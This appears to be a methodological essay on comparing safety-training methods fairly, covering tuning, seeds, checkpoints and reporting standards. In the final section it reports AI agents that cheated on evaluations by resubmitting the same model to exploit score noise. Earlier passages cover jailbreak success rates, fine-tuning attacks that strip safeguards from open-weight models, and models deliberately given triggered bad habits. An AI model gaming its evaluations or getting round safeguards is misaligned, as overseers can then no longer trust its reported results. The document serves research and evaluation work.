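Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what the fine-tuned model must be able to do before they compare its safety. Fine-tuning has many hyperparameters, and almost any value is defensible if the only aim is to see what happens to safety. A short run at a low learning rate will change the model little and make it look safe. But people who fine-tune a model for use normally choose settings by accuracy on held-out examples. Applying the same rule to every method removes much of the freedom to choose settings that make a method look good, and the resulting models resemble those that people would deploy.

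Choosing each method's most accurate checkpoint does not fully equalize capability. On Science10k with Llama 1B, SafeLoRA's best accuracy was 47.4% and LoRA's was 55.4%, so any difference in safety comes with an eight-point difference in accuracy. It would be fairer to compare SafeLoRA with an earlier LoRA checkpoint that also scored about 47%. Plotting harm against accuracy for all 20 checkpoints of each method would show whether one is safer at every accuracy both can reach.

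Someone who cares more about safety than the last few points of accuracy could object to comparing the most accurate checkpoints. They could instead set a minimum accuracy in advance and compare the safest LoRA and SafeLoRA checkpoints above it. This requires separate prompts for choosing the checkpoints and for reporting their safety.

Accuracy on one task can also hide a serious loss of general ability. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, each answered with a single letter. After training on it, some models also answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. With Qwen 4B, the most accurate LoRA checkpoint had a harmful share of 48.7%, compared with 5.7% for the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, at nearly equal accuracy. This is SafeLoRA's largest safety gain in the study, but much of it probably comes from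 the model producing sentences again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, with every safety score.

The evidence comes from small models, English prompts and LoRA training, and slight differences in answer format may have lowered some accuracy scores. The choice of safety prompts also affected the results. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

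### Seeds, sampling and epochs

Even with settings and capability fixed, repeated runs can differ by more than a typical safeguard's benefit. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination. After four epochs on one dataset, Llama 1B complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. With one run per method, a safeguard that lowered compliance by five points could appear to raise it.

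Part of this spread comes from sampling the answers. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. When Fraser and colleagues retested the same fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7, its safety scores changed, and they generally varied more than the original model's. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral. The ranges for Llama overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have found a decrease.

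SafeLoRA modifies a finished LoRA model, so researchers can test the same checkpoint before and after the change. This makes the comparison more precise because both versions share a seed and a training history. Researchers lose this advantage when they select the best checkpoint separately for each method, as in the table above. Safeguards that act during training can share a seed with the baseline, but the two runs still diverge as their weights change.

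The number of epochs is another unsettled choice. Fraser and colleagues found that harm rose or stayed high as training continued, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally fell after the second epoch. Three researchers worked on both studies, so differences in lab practice are an unlikely cause. However, Fraser and colleagues measured how often a model complied with a harmful request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly measured how often its answer was harmful. When the later study applied both measures to Llama 1B trained on Alpaca, compliance rose overall while the share of harmful answers fell. The choice of measure may therefore explain at least part of the disagreement.

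### Safeguards that must hold every time

Anyone can further train a model whose weights are public. Some safeguards are meant to survive deliberate attempts to remove them, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two of these in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material toward random noise. TAR trains a model so that dangerous knowledge it has unlearned should be hard to restore.

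The original RepNoise test used the training data in a fixed order and had no other randomness, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the test with five seeds. The published result was within the range they found, but in some cases the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. Results for TAR also varied across repeated tests. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a standard one, protection was generally weaker and failures were more consistent.

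TAR also damaged unrelated abilities. The latest version tested scored about 5% on GSM8K, compared with 74% for the original model, and often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Because the model lost these other abilities too, a low score on dangerous knowledge is weaker evidence that the safeguard worked as intended.

Averaging over seeds is the wrong way to summarize a safeguard meant to withstand fine-tuning, because a person trying to remove it can repeat the training and keep the run that worked. If protection fails in 20% of runs, the average may look reassuring, but someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike a lucky tuning score, the worst run produces a model that someone can keep and use. If fresh prompts confirm that the model is unsafe, the harm is real.

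A small number of runs is weak evidence that a safeguard always holds. At 95% confidence, a safeguard with no failures in five runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, and showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a failure. The worst observed result also tends to get worse as runs accumulate, so comparing two safeguards by their worst results requires the same number of runs for each.

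*TamperBench* (2026) applies worst-case scoring to 21 language models. For each kind of tampering, it searches over training settings and keeps the most harmful result in which the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning drops by no more than 10%. This limit prevents an attack from counting as successful if it makes the model useless.

For a company that fine-tunes a model once for customer service, average harm is a better guide to what to expect. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) still argues for limiting how often fine-tuning reduces safety, rather than how much it reduces safety on average.

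Qi and colleagues examined only two methods and do not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible. They consider both methods early progress, accept that later versions may work better, and note that the existing ones may still make misuse harder in some cases. A safeguard that only prevents accidental damage would also be valuable, provided that its developers state this limit. They mainly ask developers to specify which modifications a safeguard should withstand and to test it thoroughly against those.

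### A retraining baseline with too low a learning rate

Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave and then test whether a safety method can remove the behavior. The obvious baseline is to retrain the model on examples of good behavior. In experiments from 2026, this baseline could look ineffective just because its learning rate was too low.

Qwen 235B was first trained to have simple bad habits, such as ignoring an instruction about which language to use whenever a certain marker appeared. It was then retrained on prompts for which it already behaved well, to test whether the good behavior would spread to the others. In several settings, dividing the learning rate by ten meant that removing the habit took far more than ten times as many steps. A habit that a high rate removed in 100 steps could remain after 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate, and in some cases after 50,000.

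A researcher who used only the lower rate could wrongly conclude that the habit is hard to train away, or that a more elaborate method is needed. The number of steps varied by up to a factor of about four between repeated runs, so the smallest differences are uncertain, but the largest far exceed this variation. High rates also reduced the model's performance on reasoning and instruction-following tests. A little extra training on such tasks often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the bad behavior, which suggests the model had kept the underlying abilities.

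A test can also make a safety method look more effective than it is. Some models deliberately built to misbehave are so fragile that training them to talk like a pirate removes the bad behavior. Success on such a model is weak evidence for an elaborate safety method unless unrelated training has failed to remove the same behavior.

### When each setting is a trade-off

Most safeguards have a setting that controls their strength, so one score per method can be misleading. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as subtly harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers wanted a defense that would stop this spread but still let the model learn from the training data, so they counted bad medical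 answers as a sign of learning.

One defense penalizes KL divergence from the original model. The table shows its effect on Qwen 2.5 7B after training on the medical data.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
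| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

A penalty weight of 0.03 halves the spread without reducing learning, while a weight of 0.3 stops the spread but also prevents most of the learning. Kaczér and colleagues chose 0.1 for their main comparison. At that weight, the model scored 0% on arithmetic with the meanings of plus and times swapped, compared with 30% after ordinary training. On questions about texts in Faroese, it did slightly better than after ordinary training, so the penalty's effect on learning depends on the task as well as the weight.

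Another defense, LDIFS, penalizes changes in the model's internal activations. It had almost no effect at any of the same five penalty weights. But the two penalties measure different quantities, so equal weights do not make them equally strong, and LDIFS might work at weights above 1.0.

Two other defenses, persona vectors and Interleaving++, did best overall. Persona vectors push the model's activations in an "evil" direction during training, which reduces the pressure on its weights to move that way. Interleaving++ mixes in ordinary instruction data, selected because misaligned models assign it a much lower probability than aligned ones do. Kaczér and colleagues used a steering strength of 5 for persona vectors, the highest they tried, and 5% extra data for Interleaving++.

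These settings were kept for a 32B model. On the medical data, Interleaving++ left 7.9% of general answers misaligned, compared with 0.4% for persona vectors. With 50% extra data, Interleaving++ also reached 0.4%, and 60% of its medical answers showed the trained behavior, compared with 3% for persona vectors. The extra data increases the compute needed for training, but the large gap in misalignment came from the amount of extra data used.

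Methods can be compared at unequal settings without anyone noticing. Kaczér and colleagues report using 5% extra data for all versions of interleaving, but for the version that uses answers written by the original model, the numbers in their main comparison match their own results for 20%.

Comparing defenses at equal levels of learning is fairer. On the 7B model, three settings left 52% to 53% of medical answers misaligned, about the same as training with no defense.

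| Defense and setting | Misaligned general answers | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, weight 0.03 | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| Persona vectors, strength 1 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Interleaving++, 5% extra data | 1.5% | 10.6% |

At this level of learning, persona vectors are clearly better than the KL penalty at preventing misalignment, and the two methods produce about as many incoherent answers. Interleaving++ produces slightly fewer misaligned answers than persona vectors but many more incoherent ones. The one-point difference in misalignment between Interleaving++ and persona vectors is too small to rank them, because each figure comes from a single run and two results for the same KL setting on legal data were 2.2% and 3.0%.

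## What a comparison of safety methods should report

Outsiders can find implementation-level confounds only if researchers disclose enough detail. Kaczér and colleagues published results for every amount of extra data they tried, so readers can see that some numbers in their main comparison match the results for a different amount than the one they state. Conferences ask authors for some of this information, but rarely for enough to show whether the comparison treated the baseline fairly.

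### What current checklists cover

The NeurIPS conference added the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist to its submission form in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the program and reprints the form. Authors state whether their paper includes, among other things, a link to the code, the range of hyperparameters, the rule for choosing the best configuration, the exact number of evaluation runs, and an average with a measure of variation.

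A paper can include all of this and still make an unfair comparison. In the robot example, the group could truthfully list 50 settings for its own method, the defaults for the older one and three runs of each. No item on the form covers equal tuning for the baseline, fresh seeds for the final runs, smoothing or the choice of checkpoint. Dodge and colleagues introduced a similar checklist for language-processing conferences, along with their curves of score against tuning budget. Their checklist adds the number of search trials but has no separate item for the baseline's trials.

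Newer forms go into more detail about error bars. The version in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes instructions to name the source of the variation, explain the calculation, and state whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors can still answer "No", as *LoopRPT* (2026) does, explaining that its results are averages over three seeds without error bars or significance tests. Under the same question, *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) explains that its results are "a mean of the best hyperparameter results across three seeds". A mean alone does not show the spread, and this one is too high if the same seeds were also used to choose the hyperparameters.

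### Missing details in a comparison of SAC and DDPG

Patterson and colleagues give advice on equal tuning and fresh seeds that goes further than these checklists. They also show how much a paper can leave out. The 2018 paper that introduced SAC reported that it beat the older algorithm DDPG on HalfCheetah, with five runs of each. Patterson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 runs, following the procedure described in the paper, and SAC's scores were lower and more variable than published.

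Several examples in the released code began training with 10,000 random actions, which the paper did not mention. When Patterson and colleagues added this phase, SAC's average came close to the published one. They reproduced the narrow published spread only when they kept the best five of their 30 seeds. They don't know whether the original researchers selected seeds or happened to get five similar runs.

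The code for the baseline, DDPG, also had a possible bug: it treated episodes it had cut short as ones that had really ended. With better settings and a different kind of exploration noise, DDPG matched SAC and probably beat it when neither algorithm had the random phase. Adding the phase improved both. If the original paper had reported the random phase, every run's score and DDPG's settings, readers could have questioned the ranking without repeating the experiment.

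### Guidelines for testing language models

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all the questions someone might have asked. It recommends reporting a standard error for every score, correcting it when questions come in related groups, sampling several answers per question, and calculating how many questions a study needs. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction for groups tripled the standard error.

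Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, since both usually find the same questions hard. The standard error of the gap is then

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and ρ is the correlation between their scores. If both standard errors are 2 points and ρ is 0.5, the error of the gap falls from 2.8 points to 2.0 at no extra cost.

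These formulas describe two finished models. A comparison of training methods must also allow for the variation between seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of s across seeds and each method has n training runs, the total error is about

√(2s²/n + SE²)

where SE is the error from the questions. With s = 3 points, three runs per method and SE = 1 point, the total is 2.6 points. Using ten times as many questions lowers it only to 2.5. A paper can follow all of Miller's advice and still give intervals that are much too narrow for a claim about training methods.

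In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, an attack that searches for text that gets a model to comply with harmful requests, against Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the standard system message (general instructions placed before the conversation) and on 47% without it. Among reasonable configurations that kept a system message, the success rate still ranged from 71% to 85%. If two groups configured their test programs differently, this variation could look like a difference between their defenses.

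Beyer and colleagues recommend documenting these details, giving competing attacks equal budgets, and checking a judge model's verdicts by hand on about 100 examples. They also recommend reporting how often a defended model refuses harmless requests. Many safety datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 42% to 58%. Their closing recommendations do not cover tuning budgets or training seeds for the defenses.

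### Whether checklists changed practice

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) compared 10,405 responses to the NLP reproducibility checklist from 2020 and 2021 with earlier papers that researchers had checked by hand. More submissions reported hyperparameters, validation results and summary statistics after the checklist was introduced, though the improvement may have stalled soon afterward.

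The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the later figures rely on authors' own reports. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed that code was available for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that if language-processing authors overstated code availability as much, the true share of papers with code would be about 33%, not the reported 46%.

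The share of final NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The checklist alone probably did not cause this, because NeurIPS also introduced a code-sharing policy that year, and the ICML conference reached 67% by encouraging authors to submit code. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the research itself improved.

Papers still report variation poorly. At NeurIPS 2019, 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable, although only 9% were primarily theoretical. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) audits 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and finds evidence of repeated training in ten (one of the 15 on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents or mixed settings). Readers can't estimate seed noise from the results in the other 32. Neither checklist records the baseline's trials separately, so the responses don't show how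 often baselines received equal tuning.

### A proposed standard

We drew up the standard below from the existing guidelines and the faults in the comparisons described so far. Each item applies to every method in a comparison, including the baselines.

| What to report | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Codebase and commit (the exact saved version) | Bugs and unreported details in one program |
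| Both methods in shared code, or all four combinations of method and code | A lead that comes from the program |
| Search ranges and number of tuning trials | A baseline with too little tuning or a poor range |
| Fresh seeds for the final runs | A score raised by picking lucky settings |
| Every seed's result, including failed runs | An average that depends on one run, or missing failures |
| Interval and how the researchers computed it | A gap that chance could explain |
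| Raw curves beside smoothed ones, with the averaging window | Hidden violations and unequal lag |
| Checkpoint rule, fixed before the results are known | One method's best checkpoint against the other's last |
| Capability and safety together | Safety that comes from refusing everything or learning nothing |
| Worst run, if the claim is a guarantee | A rare failure hidden by the average |

Running all four combinations of method and code, as Engstrom and colleagues did for PPO and TRPO, also shows whether one method benefits more from the newer code. Researchers can show that they set the checkpoint rule in advance by publishing a dated copy before the final runs.

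### The robot comparison, repeated

Suppose the group with the delivery robot fills in this table for its original comparison and then repeats the experiment properly. The numbers are invented. Where a cell has two values, the new method's value comes first.

| Item | Original comparison | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Codebase and commit | Group's own program; older release, version not stated | Group's program, one commit for both |
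| Shared-code control | None | Both methods in the group's program |
| Tuning trials | 50; none | 50; 50, with published ranges |
| Seeds for final runs | The same three used for tuning; three | Ten fresh seeds each |
| Points per seed, new method | 27, 17, 16 | 14, 15, 16, 16, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 20 |
| Points per seed, older method | 15, 14, 13 | 13, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 17, 18, 19, 19 |
| 95% t interval for the lead | −9 to 21 | −1.3 to 2.3 |
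| Highest cost on the new method's curve | 24, after 20-epoch averaging | 70, in the raw data |
| Checkpoint | Best; last | Last for both |
| Average points and cost | 20 at 24; 14 at 22 | 17.0 at 24; 16.5 at 22 |
| Highest cost of any final policy | Not reported | 41; 25 |

The lead shrinks from 6 points to 0.5 as the group corrects four faults in turn. Scoring the last checkpoint of both methods reduces it to 5 points, and running the same settings on fresh seeds reduces it to 3. Moving the older method into the newer program reduces it to 1.5, and tuning the older method reduces it to 0.5. Each correction's share of the change could be different if the group made the corrections in another order.

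The group had planned to report that its method scores six points higher within the cost limit, but it can now say only that the two methods score about the same when tuned equally in the same program. Part of its claim about the packages still holds, because the new program with tuned settings beats the older release with default settings by three points on fresh seeds.

The safety claim also changes. The new method's average cost is within the limit of 25, but two of its ten final policies exceed it, with costs of 27 and 41, so the group can't promise that every trained robot will keep to the limit. None of the older method's policies exceeds the limit, but this is weak evidence that the older method is safer. If both methods failed equally often, two failures among the 20 runs would both come from the new method about 24% of the time.

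### A reduced version for large models

A developer who can train a large model only once with each method can't use fresh seeds or run a full search over settings at that size, but can still report everything that needs no retraining: the code versions, the settings tried, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the raw curves, and the capability and safety results. Both methods should start from the same checkpoint and use the same data, in the same order where possible. The developer should also tune both methods on a smaller model and run at least ten seeds there.

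Better testing can partly compensate for having few models. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap a study can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. But this does not reduce the variation between training runs.

The standard deviation of the smaller model's scores across seeds, s, can be used to judge a lead on the large model. With one run per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is √2 × s from seeds alone. A lead must therefore exceed about 2.8s, or two standard errors, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If s is 2 points, a lead of 4 points is inconclusive. This rule assumes that scores vary equally at both sizes. Rankings can also change with size, as those of SimPO and DPO did in Li's experiments.

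| Claim | Whether the reduced version can support it |
|---|---|
| This model is safer than that one on this test | Yes, if the gap exceeds the testing error |
| The training method caused the difference | Only for a gap much larger than plausible seed, code and tuning effects |
| The method is better when both are well tuned | No |
| Training again would produce an equally safe model | No |

### When machines search over methods

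Automated search makes selection bias more serious because machines can try far more methods than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train away ten faults, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

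The best method for a fault was typically selected from about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each had one noisy evaluation, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents scenarios to draw out bad behavior.

For each fault, the leading method with the highest score on the hidden benchmark was chosen for testing with Petri. This made the hidden benchmark a validation set and left Petri as the only independent test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost all the audits. The agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. That ranking did not use the hidden scores, so selection bias can't easily explain the result. But when the agents optimized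 only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

The same audit can be an independent test in one experiment and the target of the search in another. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores to guide its search. The best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because 65% is the highest of many scores on the audit that guided the search, a fair estimate would require a new audit. Hidden benchmarks also become less useful as people and machines reuse them, and Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new ones regularly, perhaps every quarter.

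Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that the researchers worked on. Tuning was extremely unequal, since the agents received feedback after every attempt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In a more even test, 30 automated searches that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. The agents' lead over people may therefore come more from the amount of search than from better initial ideas.

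Monitoring identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Retesting the leading methods with fresh evaluations would remove most of the benefit of resubmitting.

The study also shows why researchers should report capability scores, not just whether a model passed a check. A method failed the check only if its 95% interval on a capability test was entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every method passed.

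Miller's paired comparison would have been more sensitive, because both models answered the same questions. If two models score near 70% on 200 questions and their per-question scores have a correlation of 0.5, a drop of about 6 points is statistically significant. The models' separate confidence intervals stop overlapping only at a drop of about 13 points.

### Cost, box-ticking and small laboratories

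An obvious objection to the proposed standard is the extra work and computation it requires. Many of its items take little of either because researchers already have the information, but tuning the baseline and running fresh seeds can require many more training runs. The robot group's original comparison took 153 runs: three for each of 50 settings, plus three of the baseline. A comparison with equal tuning and ten fresh seeds per method would take 320.

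Patterson and colleagues suggest a design that needs fewer runs and deliberately puts the new method at a disadvantage. If the robot group gave the baseline 50 tuning trials and its own method five, the comparison would take 185 runs. A clear win for the new method would then be convincing, because more tuning would probably increase its lead. If the new method lost or tied, the group would learn little about the methods.

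When even that requires too much compute, Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to choose a different question that they can answer with the computers they have. They compare this to an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat and so has to do different research. Faster simulators also make more experiments feasible, as CRAX did for safe RL.

Beyer and colleagues argue that saving effort on one paper can increase the total work research requires, because later groups have to rerun every baseline on their own setup. They also present the opposing view that small experiments can reveal large effects and that machine learning has advanced despite noisy measurements. The opposing view is a good reason to allow small exploratory studies, but it doesn't justify ranking two methods whose scores differ by one point.

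Authors may also fill in a longer form carelessly. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would suggest. They suspect that some authors ticked every box without checking their papers. Only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

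Asking for values instead of "yes" or "no" makes careless answers easier to spot. For example, "50 trials for our method, none for the baseline" reveals unequal tuning that "yes, we report hyperparameters" would not. Readers also need the search ranges, because 50 trials in a poor range prove little.

Someone also has to check the answers against the code. NeurIPS reviewers looked at the code in about 43% of the reviews that recorded it as available. Software could do some of this checking. In the Anthropic study, agents had to describe each method before training, and the system froze the description before there were any results. An AI monitor compared the description with the code and rejected methods whose descriptions left out important details, such as a training hyperparameter.

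The standard favors large laboratories when the claim is that one training method is better than another for very large models. Smaller groups can test such claims on smaller models or compare only finished models. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include a small fixed set of prompts for development and reserve the full set for headline claims. Large laboratories could also publish well-tuned baselines with their code and every seed's result, so that smaller groups could build on them without repeating the tuning.

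If a large laboratory tries hundreds of settings and publishes the best score without disclosing its tuning budget, a small laboratory that scores lower can't tell whether the method or the search made the difference. Some disclosure rules may be harder for companies to follow, because their code is often proprietary. At NeurIPS 2019, authors from industry were less likely than academics to share code, but their papers had a higher acceptance rate.
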